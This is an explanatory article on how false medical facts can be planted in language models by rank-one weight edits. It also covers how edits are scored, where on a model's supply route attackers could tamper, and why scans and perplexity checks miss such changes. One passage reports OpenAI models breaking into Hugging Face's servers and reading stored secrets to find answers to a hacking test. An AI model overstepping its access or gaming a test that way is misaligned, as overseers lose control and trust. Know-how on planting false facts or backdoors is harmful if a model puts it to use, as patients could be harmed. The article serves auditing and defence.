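# Malicious edits to medical AI models, and how to detect and audit them

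## How a single medical fact can be changed inside a language model

A medical language model answers clinical questions by predicting text one token, or short piece, at a time. What it can state about drugs and diseases without looking anything up depends on its weights, the numbers its neural network learns during training. The developer saves these in a checkpoint (a file or set of files storing the weights as they were at one moment), and every hospital or company that runs the model loads a copy.

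Since about 2020, researchers have published methods for knowledge editing, which means changing what a trained model says about a chosen fact without retraining it. A developer can use these methods to update a model to match a new guideline. Anyone else who can write to the checkpoint can use them to plant a false dose or indication, and may leave most other answers unchanged. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this a dual-use risk in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. Which checks could find an edit depends on how it changes the numbers in the checkpoint.

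### Where a fact sits in the network

Insulin treats hyperglycaemia, too much sugar in the blood. Because insulin lowers blood sugar, a model that recommended it for hypoglycaemia, too little sugar, would be giving advice that can kill. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. They give the model the unfinished sentence "Insulin is a common medication that treats" and compare the probabilities of "hyperglycaemia" and "hypoglycaemia" as endings. Researchers who study model editing write such a fact as a triple: a subject (insulin), a relation (treats) and an object (hyperglycaemia). An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation.

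The models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the text. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP contains two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the function turn the token's vector into a longer vector, called the key. The second matrix turns the key into an output, called the value, which the layer adds to the token's vector.

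On this view, the second matrix works somewhat like a lookup table. It takes the key for "insulin" and returns a value that carries properties of insulin, including what it treats. Unlike the rows of a real table, though, the entries are all stored in the same set of numbers.

Most of the evidence for this picture comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual sentences in three ways: normally, with noise added to the subject's tokens, and with the same noise but selected internal vectors restored to their clean values. Noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring MLP outputs in a run of middle layers, at the subject's last token, raised it by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for restoring attention outputs at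 the same token.

This is good evidence that middle MLP layers help recall facts, but weaker evidence that each fact is stored in one place. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well, and their editing method uses a layer fixed in advance for each model (layer 6 in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights). The subtitle of a later paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), refers to "surprising differences" between locating knowledge and editing it. An auditor should therefore not count on finding an edit in the layer where tracing places the fact.

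### The rank-one update

The method of Meng and colleagues, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, replaces the second matrix of one MLP layer:

$$W^* = W + \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $W$ is the original matrix and $W^*$ its replacement.
- $k$ is the key for the subject. It is an average over several short texts that end in the subject's name, so that the edit does not depend on one wording.
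- $v_{\text{new}}$ is a value that makes the model finish the sentence with the new object. A numerical search finds it, with a penalty for disturbing how the model describes the subject in general. The search itself changes no weights.
- $Wk$ is the value that the unedited layer produces for the subject, so $v_{\text{new}} - Wk$ is the correction the edit has to make.
- $C$ is the (uncentred) covariance of many keys, $C = KK^T$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from a large sample of ordinary text. It records which directions in the space of keys the model uses heavily. $C^{-1}$ is its inverse.
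- The superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator $(C^{-1}k)^T k$ is a single number, and dividing by it makes $W^*k$ come out at exactly $v_{\text{new}}$.

Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the original row. Such a matrix has rank one, which is why the edit is called a rank-one edit.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. Suppose $W$ already maps the old keys $K$ to their values $V$ with the least squared error possible, which implies $WKK^T = VK^T$. The new matrix $W^*$ must fit the old pairs as closely as possible while satisfying $W^*k = v_{\text{new}}$ exactly. Adding that condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, a column of unknowns, gives $W^*KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^T$. Subtracting the first equation and writing $C = KK^T$ gives $(W^* - W)C = \Lambda k^T$, so $W^* = W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k)^T$. Substituting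 this into $W^*k = v_{\text{new}}$ determines $\Lambda$ and yields the update above.

The derivation needs $C$ to have an inverse. In the medical paper, Han and colleagues give the same update but write $C = kk^T$, the covariance of a single key. That matrix has rank one, so for any key longer than one number it has no inverse and the formula is undefined. They take the solution from Meng and colleagues, so this is most likely a slip in notation, and the many-key version is the right one for checking their mathematics. They also call the attack "gradient-based" in some places and a "closed-form" update in others. Both descriptions are accurate, because gradient steps find $v_{\text{new}}$ and the closed formula writes it into the matrix.

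### A worked example, and why edits leak

Let keys and values have only two numbers each, and let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is $k = (1,0)$ and the editor wants the value $v_{\text{new}} = (0,1)$. The old value is $Wk = (1,0)$ and the correction is $(-1,1)$. The row $(C^{-1}k)^T$ is $(1,0)$ and the denominator is 1. So

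$$W^* = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$ because it is orthogonal to $k$. But the edit also unintentionally changed the output for a mixed key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. This key points partly in the direction of $k$, so it received 0.6 of the correction.

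Any other key $q$ receives the correction multiplied by $(C^{-1}k)^T q \,/\, (C^{-1}k)^T k$. If the key for another glucose-lowering drug overlaps with the key for insulin, an edit to insulin will also change that drug's value. Side effects should therefore be most likely among the edited subject's close relatives, which helps testers choose what to check.

The covariance matrix $C$ is meant to limit this. Suppose the sample of ordinary text had contained the key $(0.6,0.8)$ nine times, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ once each. Then $C$ would no longer be the identity, and the same edit would pass only about 0.09 of the correction to the mixed key instead of 0.6. But the rarer key $(0,1)$, which the edit previously left unchanged, would move by about 0.64 of the correction in the opposite direction. ROME thus protects keys that are common in ordinary text but can disturb rare ones more. Its covariance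 comes from Wikipedia, so rare clinical topics may get less protection than common general ones, though this is an inference from the formula, not a measured result.

### What "1.1% of the weights" means

Han and colleagues report that their attack manipulates "just 1.1% of the weights". In GPT-J, one of the models they attacked, that 1.1% is a single matrix, the second MLP matrix. Keys in GPT-J have 16,384 numbers and values have 4,096, so the matrix has 16,384 × 4,096 entries, or about 67 million of the model's six billion weights.

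The percentage makes the edit sound both larger and smaller than it is. Almost every one of those 67 million entries changes a little, so a number-by-number comparison with an untouched copy would show a whole matrix out of place. Yet one column of 4,096 numbers and one row of 16,384 describe the entire change. That is 20,480 numbers, or roughly 40 kilobytes at two bytes each, against a checkpoint of about 12 gigabytes. (Rounding in the saved file blurs the pattern slightly.)

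### How researchers score an edit

Three measures recur, under a confusing variety of names.

| Measure | What it counts | After a false edit to insulin | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | How often the model gives the new answer | "Insulin treats…" ends in "hypoglycaemia" | Efficacy, reliability, average success rate |
| Portability | How often the model uses the new fact in related questions | The model advises insulin for a patient with low blood sugar | Generalisation (in some papers) |
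| Locality | How often unrelated answers stay the same | The model still describes aspirin as it did before | Specificity, retention |

Many papers also rephrase the edited question, which is a milder test than portability because the answer stays the same.

Papers may use the same name for metrics that they compute differently. Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would not produce it. Han and colleagues count matching tokens. For locality, *MedMKEB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the edited model's answer with the original model's, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as preserved. *MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025) requires the answer to be both unchanged and correct.

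The choice of "unrelated" questions matters even more. When Meng and colleagues sampled them from a wide pool of facts, every editing method they tried on GPT-2 XL scored between 23% and 25%, close to the unedited model, so the measure could not be used to distinguish careful edits from clumsy ones. The differences appeared when the questions were about neighbouring subjects. On GPT-J, ROME produced the new answer in 99.9% of 2,000 cases and kept the right answer for neighbours in 78.9%, down from 83.0% before editing. The algebra predicts some leakage of this kind, and in this test it was about four points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact produced the new answer in 100% of cases but left only 10.3% of the neighbours intact.

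A ROME edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Similarly, a model with an altered answer to "what does insulin treat?" might still answer "which drug treats hyperglycaemia?" correctly. A tester who asks only the second question could miss the edit, but asking both would reveal a contradiction to investigate.

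### Other ways to change an answer

Editing is one of several routes to a different answer, and they leave different traces.

| Route | What someone changes | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing | Selected weights, aimed at a chosen fact | Yes, often in one or a few matrices |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training on new examples | Yes, usually many |
| Data poisoning | Text in the data from which a model learns | Yes, as a result of training on that text |
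| Prompt | Instructions or text in the model's input | No |
| Retrieved documents | The collection from which a system fetches text before answering | No |

An attacker who poisons training data needs access to the training text but not to the checkpoint. The developer's own training run puts the false fact into the model, so the official release may be the bad copy. An attacker who edits a model needs the checkpoint but no training data, and a clean version exists somewhere to compare against. Prompts and retrieved documents don't change the checkpoint, so inspecting the weights won't reveal a false guideline in the hospital's document store.

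The boundary of model editing is not perfectly sharp. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) counts fine-tuning as a family of editing methods when its purpose is to insert particular facts. It also describes "parameter-preserving" editors, which keep the new facts in an added component beside the model. MedREK, for example, stores each correction outside the model and adds it to the input when a question matches. These edits change answers much as weight edits do, but they leave every bit of the original weights unchanged, so a check that covers only the weights would not detect them.

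### Why honest developers edit medical models, and how well it works

Xia and colleagues give revised treatment guidelines, newly discovered drug interactions and retracted clinical findings as reasons to edit a medical model. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to individual recommendations from successive versions of clinical guidelines. Retraining a model for each change would be slow and expensive, whereas an edit took between about 1 and 43 seconds on a single graphics processor in tests by Xu and colleagues. A hospital may therefore find that a model's weights differ from the published ones for a legitimate reason, so the difference alone does not show malice.

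Medical edits have proved less reliable than early results on general knowledge suggested. Chen and colleagues built a test, MedEditBench, from medical exam questions that the model being tested had answered wrongly. They edited the right answer into the model and asked again, using six methods on three models of 3 to 8 billion weights. Edits mostly succeeded less than 50% of the time, compared with reported rates of over 90% for general facts. With ROME, the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 37.0% and 32.7% on the two question sets. After a single ROME edit, that model also got more than a third of the off-topic questions wrong, though it had answered them all correctly before.

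Chen and colleagues blame the practice of editing in only the answer, which the model then repeats without connecting it to anything else. When they had the model write a short justification from a reference text and edited that in instead, average performance rose by between 6.3% and 11.3%, depending on the model. Scoring probably also explains some of the gap between these results and the general-knowledge results, since giving the right exam answer is a harder test than making one word more probable than another.

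Repeated edits do worse damage. After 50 edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME designed for many facts, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 77.9% to zero, and the model produced strings of random punctuation. With AlphaEdit, a newer method designed for long series of edits, the model still scored 76.5% after 100 edits. Crude editing on this scale would be hard to overlook, but an attacker who needs one false fact has no reason to make so many edits.

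Xu and colleagues used 6,987 questions to test models that read medical images as well as text. After edits with a method called MEND, the three medical models gave the new answer in 97.6% to nearly 100% of cases but applied it correctly in only 16% to 23% of related questions. Most of the other editing methods also changed many answers about unrelated images, and several preserved fewer than a third of them.

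Two benchmarks meant to improve legitimate model maintenance also measure how well a false medical fact takes hold, because their edits replace correct answers with wrong ones. Xu and colleagues used the most similar wrong option to be sure the model had not already learned the "new" fact. One item from Xia and colleagues changes the treatment for multiple carboxylase deficiency from biotin, the correct answer, to thiamine. The high success rates in Xu and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to an attack than the low ones in MedEditBench, where the task was to correct answers the model had got wrong. The models and scoring differ too much to conclude that planting errors is easier than correcting them, but the low MedEditBench scores are not evidence that malicious edits would fail.

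Xia and colleagues argue that changing weights is unsuited to medicine because it disturbs unrelated knowledge. Their results support this better for large batches of edits than for single edits. On the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, one MEMIT edit left 98.8% of unrelated answers intact, while 100 simultaneous edits left 79.5%. MedREK, which does not change the weights, kept 99.1% after 100 edits but produced the new answer only 69% of the time. On MedEditBench, however, a single MEMIT edit preserved only 48.5% to 64.8% of unrelated answers, depending on the model and question set. These percentages, called locality scores, are not comparable across benchmarks, so anyone given one by a vendor should ask which questions were used to measure it.

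*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of updating methods, drew 6,196 updates from published cancer trials and tested 12 methods on five models, using the 283 updates from 2025 onward. Further training raised accuracy on the updated treatment comparison by 49 percentage points on average, but by 19 when the question reversed the order of the two treatments. MEMIT raised accuracy by 21 points, while AlphaEdit, the most stable method in MedEditBench, lowered it by 9. Both strongly affected neighbouring facts. No method meaningfully improved performance when the model had to reason with the new fact or recommend a treatment.

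Developers are still working on the alternative, further training. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) wrote the same changes in cancer guidelines as questions in four formats and found that the format affected how well the models learned the changes.

Giving the model the new text does not fully solve the problem either. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases and fully applied it in its advice in 77.9%. In the other cases, it might omit a condition on who should receive the treatment or state a recommendation more strongly than the guideline does. Such errors can look much like tampering, even though they occur in unedited models.

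## Who could change a clinical system's answers, and at what point

An attacker who wants to plant a false fact by editing a model needs either write access to the weights a hospital runs or a way to make the hospital load a copy edited elsewhere. A clinical model may pass through several organisations before it answers a question, and each one gives an attacker a chance to tamper with it. Han and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a group downloads a model from a central repository, fine-tunes it on its own data and uploads the result for others to use. Someone may then convert the file to a smaller format, and a vendor may build it into a product and install that at the hospital.

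### From the publisher to the running model

Suppose the model is open, meaning that its developer publishes the weights. The people best placed to alter it change along the way.

| Point on the route | Who could change the model | Access they need | Trace the change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the base model | Employee, contractor, outside intruder, state | Write access to the checkpoint before release | None that a comparison of public copies would show, because the official file is the altered one. The publisher's earlier checkpoints and logs might show it |
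| Public repository | Impersonator, intruder with stolen credentials, repository employee | An account with a similar or abandoned name, or permission to write to the real one | A different account or version history, and a file that differs from the publisher's own |
| Medical fine-tuner | Employee, contractor, outside intruder | Write access to the checkpoint before or after training | A difference from the base model, but honest training also produces one |
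| File conversion or compression | Anyone who offers a converted copy, author of a malicious conversion tool | No access to the original beyond downloading it | A difference from the original, but rounding also produces one. Repeating the conversion gives a clean file to compare |
| Software vendor | Vendor employee, contractor, author of a malicious software library, cloud operator | Write access to the vendor's stored models or build system | A difference from the file the vendor received, and entries in the vendor's logs |
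| Hospital server | Hospital insider, vendor's support staff, outside intruder | Permission to replace the model file or to change which file the server loads | A difference from the file the vendor delivered, and entries in the hospital's logs |
| Running memory | Administrator, cloud operator, author of a malicious library, outside intruder | Permission to write to the memory of the running program or its graphics processor | None in the file on disk. The change disappears on restart unless the attacker repeats it |

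A state could fit several rows of the table because it could recruit an employee, pressure a company under its jurisdiction or break in from outside. It also has the resources to do so years in advance.

An edit made early on the route can reach every hospital downstream, but the attacker can't choose which ones, and later training might weaken the edit. Han and colleagues argue that a false fact in a base model can carry over to chatbots that others fine-tune from it, although in their experiments they edited each model directly. An edit on a hospital's own server affects only that hospital, but no later step is likely to undo it.

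At most stages, somebody holds an unaltered copy of the model, so an auditor can in principle compare the two. Comparison fails if the publisher's own release is bad, or if the change exists only in running memory, the stage covered by demonstrations from the security companies Eclypsium and Stealthium. Fine-tuning and conversion cause a more ordinary problem, because even legitimate work changes so many of the model's numbers that an auditor has to know what the work should have produced.

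### How outsiders have reached models

Several recent incidents and demonstrations involved the kind of access an edit would need, though none of them involved a planted medical fact.

Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, identifies each model by its publisher's name and the model's name. When a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the publisher's name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fictional company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. DentalAI deletes its account, an attacker registers the name and uploads a compromised model, and every program that fetches the model by name now loads the attacker's version. If DentalAI had first transferred the model to a new owner, users would not notice an interruption, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one until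 somebody registers the old name.

Unit 42 then tried this with real abandoned names. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running models, both still listed models under such names. For each service, Unit 42 registered one of the names, uploaded its own model and gained access to the environment where the service ran it. It also found thousands of open-source projects with the same weakness. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking their deployment. Unit 42's models carried code that opened a connection to its own servers, but a model whose weights had been edited to give a false dose could have arrived by the same route.

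Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's software kit for Vertex AI that let attackers replace a model while a customer was uploading it to the cloud. The kit used a predictable name for the storage area that held the model during upload and did not check who owned that area, so an attacker could claim the name first. The attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project identifier, which is often public, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). Unit 42 saw no real attacks using the flaw. Google completed the fix on April 15, 2026, but the faulty code was in software on customers' own machines, so The Hacker News advises them to check every notebook and training pipeline for old versions.

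Criminals have used look-alike models in real attacks. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May. Its download count reached about 244,000 in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer considers that figure almost certainly inflated. A program supplied with the model stole passwords, login tokens and keys from Windows computers. HiddenLayer linked the fake model to six other repositories, five of which had names suggesting conversions to GGUF, a file format people use to run models on their own machines. The thieves were apparently after credentials and cryptocurrency, but a key stolen from a medical software developer could also let a thief replace that developer's models.

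The most serious intrusion came two months later. An autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI (2026) then reported that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which had broken in to find the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. Hugging Face found no evidence that OpenAI's models had tampered with public models. Tampering would not have given them the test answers, so this finding reveals little about what an intruder with another goal could have done.

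### PoisonGPT, and what repositories check now

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin published *PoisonGPT*, the best-known demonstration of a planted fact in a public model. They used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that released the original.

Huynh and Hardouin then ran both versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. That conclusion is broader than the result supports, because ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landings and there was little reason to expect it to find this edit. A single question about Neil Armstrong would have found it, but testers don't know in advance which question to ask.

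Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, so they had a commercial interest in the problem. But they acknowledged that the false name was the weak part of their attack. It worked only if a user made a typing mistake, and Hugging Face already prevented outsiders from uploading under EleutherAI's real name. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly admitted what they had done.

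Repositories have since added more checks, mostly for a different danger, which is harmful code that runs when somebody opens a file. Many model files use a format called pickle, which can contain such code. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* lists automatic scans for known malware, dangerous code in pickle files and passwords left in files by mistake. The company has also added scanners from the security firms JFrog and Protect AI. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes Protect AI's product as catching pickle exploits and similar attacks in other formats. The malware scan runs on every file at every upload, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

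Someone can insert a false fact into a model by slightly changing the numbers in its file, without adding any code, so a model that recommends insulin for hypoglycaemia could pass all these scans. Signed uploads help against impersonation, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* cautions that a signature guarantees a file's origin and not its safety. If someone uploaded PoisonGPT today under a new, legitimate-looking name, the documented scans would not stop it, because none of them tests whether a model's statements are true.

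### How attractive editing is to an attacker

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the general case for concern in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that editing methods suit attackers because they are available, need little computing power, work well and are hard to detect, and that altered models can spread because nobody verifies them. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

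Open-source libraries offer many model-editing methods through a common interface, with examples that a person with limited programming skill could adapt. Huynh and Hardouin needed little more than published code to edit a model. For most attackers, the harder part is likely to be getting write access to a file that a hospital will load.

Editing a model takes little computing time. Youssef and colleagues cite tests in which MEND edited ten facts in a Llama model with seven billion weights in less than 7 seconds, while MEMIT took almost 170. The MEND figure doesn't include the time needed to train an extra network before editing. An attacker who relies on people choosing to download the model also has to give them a reason to do so. In the scenario that Youssef and colleagues describe, the attacker offers a model that may really be better at summarising news, with the false facts hidden among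 the improvements.

As evidence that edits work, they report that ROME succeeded in 99.8% of cases on GPT-2 XL, a small, old model, and in 88.1% when the question was reworded. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME on a newer model, Llama-3-8B. The edits raised the rate of planted answers from 22% to 99% on direct questions, but only from 22% to 58% on related ones. An attacker can therefore count on changing the answer to a direct question, but much less on changing the model's reasoning. Changing the direct answer may be enough when the question is about a maximum dose.

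The claim that edits are stealthy needs the most qualification. Youssef and colleagues use "stealthy" to mean that an edit leaves unrelated knowledge and general ability intact. But in tests by Mao and colleagues, the same ROME edits scored only 42% for locality, which suggests that a tester who asked about other facts would often see changes. Some single ROME edits even make a model produce nonsense, though Youssef and colleagues point to later versions that avoid this. They also argue that edits are hard to detect because they change so few weights, but this is true only for someone without a clean copy for comparison.

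Their account of how models spread is more convincing. Anyone can download a model, alter it and share it again with a claim of better performance, and the platforms do not verify that the described training produced the new weights. The low vulnerability they assign to organisations that fine-tune models is more doubtful. They base this rating on the organisations' technical skill and preference for trustworthy sources, but Unit 42 found that Google and Microsoft, which have far more skill than most fine-tuners, both listed models under names that a stranger could register.

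Youssef and colleagues also argue that editing adds new risk even though language models already make false statements, because an edit can be more targeted and more severe, and tests for broad patterns of error may miss it. This is persuasive in medicine, where ordinary errors are spread over many drugs and diseases, but an attacker can choose the one that is profitable to target.

### Motives, and the lack of a confirmed case

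Han and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a drug company, though they do not accuse any company of trying this. In their example, the attack changes a model's answer about high blood pressure from the correct one, that beta blockers are generally not the first choice, to the claim that they are a primary choice. Such an edit would suit a commercial motive because it could shift many prescriptions without causing a sudden injury that would prompt an investigation. It would also have to reach many hospitals to be worth the legal risk, which favours an attack early on the model's route to them.

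Their other examples fit sabotage better. One attacked model gives 8,000 milligrams as the daily limit for acetaminophen (paracetamol), twice the real maximum. Another describes aspirin as generally safe for all children, although it can cause Reye's syndrome in those recovering from flu or chickenpox. A dismissed employee, an extortionist or a hostile state might want to cause such harm, or only to show that it could happen.

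Money can also motivate someone to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Youssef and colleagues imagine a bank whose model approves any loan application that contains certain words. An attacker could similarly exploit a model that screens requests for expensive treatment. Youssef and colleagues cite one editing method that installed backdoors in about two minutes with as few as 15 examples, and the backdoors survived later fine-tuning.

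Neither Han and colleagues nor Youssef and colleagues report a confirmed malicious edit of a clinical system in use. The incidents at Hugging Face involved stolen credentials and malware, while PoisonGPT and Unit 42's work were demonstrations. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare because, as Youssef and colleagues observe, a user who notices a false answer will probably blame the model's ordinary limitations. A successful edit would then go unrecognized unless somebody compared the weights with a clean copy.

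### Easier ways to get the same false answer

Someone who already has access to a hospital's system may not need to edit the model's weights to change its answers. Most products put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each question, and an attacker can add a false dosing rule to it with a text editor in a few seconds. Changing one line in a guideline that the system retrieves is about as easy. Neither edit requires knowledge of neural networks, and the attacker can undo it before anyone looks.

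An attacker could also alter the question before it reaches the model. Youssef and colleagues describe this risk for remote models, using IKE, an editing method that puts the new fact into the prompt. An attacker who poisons the training data, a method Alber and colleagues studied for medical misinformation, has little control over what the model learns.

An attacker without access to the hospital has more reason to alter the weights. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model controls every number in the file, but not the prompts and documents that hospitals will later use with it. Altered weights are also harder to notice, because a pharmacist can spot a wrong dose by reading a system prompt or a guideline but not by reading a weight matrix. The change may also last longer, since hospitals revise their documents regularly but may use the same weights for months.

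Retrieval gives some protection against the attack, because a correct guideline in the input competes with the false fact in the weights. Han and colleagues warn that a manipulated model might still direct users to incorrect information, and that clinicians short of time may not check for subtle differences between guidelines. They expect detection to be even harder when the model acts as an agent over several steps, because the user may be unable to trace the error to its source.

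On balance, a hospital insider would probably alter the prompt or the documents, and an attacker further up the route would alter the weights.

### When the hospital rents a model it cannot see

Many of the most capable models are available only as hosted services, where the hospital sends text to the provider's computers and receives an answer. Privacy is a common reason to avoid these services. Han and colleagues expect medical models to run on site because providers might store what users send. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that a US healthcare organisation blocked a clinical decision tool after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records.

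When a model is hosted in the provider's data centre, a hospital employee can't alter its weights, and an impersonator on a public repository can't affect them unless the provider downloads the wrong model. The provider's employees, contractors and cloud operator still can, a point Youssef and colleagues make about proprietary models generally. Even a leading developer's internal systems can be compromised. Axios reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

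The hospital also loses most of its ways to check the model. It can't compare the model file with a clean copy or inspect the network's internal activity. It can ask the same clinical questions at intervals and look for changes, but answers can also change for innocent reasons, such as a new model version, a revised system prompt or random variation in the output. Only the provider has the records needed to distinguish these from a malicious edit.

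| Arrangement | Who can alter the weights | What the hospital can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Open model on the hospital's own server | Hospital staff, support staff, intruders, and anyone earlier on the route | The file, the running system, the prompt, the documents and the answers |
| Open model on a rented cloud machine | The same people, and the cloud operator | The file and the answers, but the hardware only through evidence from the operator |
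| Hosted model | The provider's staff, contractors and cloud operator, and intruders | The answers, and any prompts or documents that the hospital supplies |

A vendor's product can combine these arrangements. The hospital may see only a web page, while the vendor runs an open model that came from a public repository and that someone fine-tuned and converted. The model could then be changed at any point on the longer route, without the hospital being able to see it. Before signing a contract, a hospital should ask which model the product uses, who supplied the file, who can change it, and whether the vendor will give notice before changing it.

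## What planted medical facts do to a model's answers

The fullest evidence on planted medical facts comes from Han and colleagues, who used the rank-one update to plant 1,025 false biomedical facts in four open models with six to eight billion weights each. The models were GPT-J, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron, a version of Llama-2 further trained on medical text. Other researchers have since tested edits in newer models and on harder questions. Most of these tests used general knowledge rather than medical facts, but they help show how much a planted fact affects a model's other answers.

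### The experiment by Han and colleagues

Han and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the test material on 928 biomedical topics. It includes 5,125 test prompts, five for each fact. Some reword the false fact, and others cover related or unrelated matters. On average, the edits made the model less likely to complete a prompt with the true ending and much more likely to complete it with the false one, including on reworded prompts.

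The edited models also generated details that supported the false fact. The model with the doubled acetaminophen limit gave 8,000 milligrams as the threshold for liver damage and added that the limit "applies to the eight-pack of the drug". The model that described aspirin as safe for all children also generated a claim that there were no reports of specific side effects. The eight-pack remark might make a careful reader suspicious, but the beta-blocker edit left no such clue, and beta blockers are a real treatment for high blood pressure.

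The 2024 paper presents most of its success rates as charts, but an earlier version gives exact figures for a different set of 1,038 facts. In *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-J gave the false ending a higher probability than the true one in 2.4% of cases before editing and 99.7% after. With reworded prompts, the rate rose from 3.9% to 95.0%. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older model, gave similar results. As in Meng and colleagues' tests, an edit only had to make the false ending more probable than the true one to count as a success.

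Han and colleagues conclude that the model is "not merely parroting" the false statement but has absorbed it into its wider knowledge. To test this, they gave the edited model sentence openings about other aspects of the subject, such as "Insulin acts by", and measured how closely its completions resembled the false statement. In the 2023 tests of GPT-J, the resemblance increased in 79.8% of cases. The 2024 paper reports a statistically significant increase (p = 2.59 × 10⁻²⁴¹), but a tiny p-value does not show that the increase was large. Resemblance is also weak evidence that the model has absorbed the statement, because a sentence denying that insulin treats hypoglycaemia can use almost the same words as one asserting it.

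The sample texts in the 2023 version are more informative, but they show mixed results. After the insulin edit, GPT-J wrote that insulin's main use is to prevent hypoglycaemia. It then wrote that insulin stimulates the liver to make and release glucose, which is the opposite of its real effect but fits the false fact. However, it also wrote that eating is the usual treatment for hypoglycaemia, which is closer to the truth. After another edit, which blamed mosquitoes for Rocky Mountain spotted fever (ticks carry it), the model went off topic and described flooding and winter weather in Colorado. No clinician would act on that answer, but GPT-J dates from 2021 and its text was weak even without edits.

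A physician with 12 years' experience checked 50 of the machine-written test entries and judged 47 consistent with the intended false statement, two almost consistent and one inconsistent. At that rate, about 60 of the 1,025 entries would be imperfect, too few to change the main result. But Han and colleagues reported the same numbers in 2023 for the earlier dataset, which GPT-3.5 wrote, so it is unclear whether the physician also checked the new one. The physician checked only whether the entries matched their false statements, not whether clinicians would believe the answers.

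Han and colleagues also compared the rank-one edit with fine-tuning on the same false statements. In one version they fine-tuned a single MLP layer, and in another they also fine-tuned the attention weights. The rank-one edit did better on edit success, reworded questions, portability and locality. They describe the fine-tuning as a data poisoning attack, but the comparison does not test planting many varied documents, as a real poisoner would.

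### What unchanged perplexity means

Han and colleagues say that their attacks are hard to detect, mainly because the edits left the models' perplexity unchanged. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to each actual token, given the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. In the 2023 tests, GPT-J scored 7.82 both before and after the attack.

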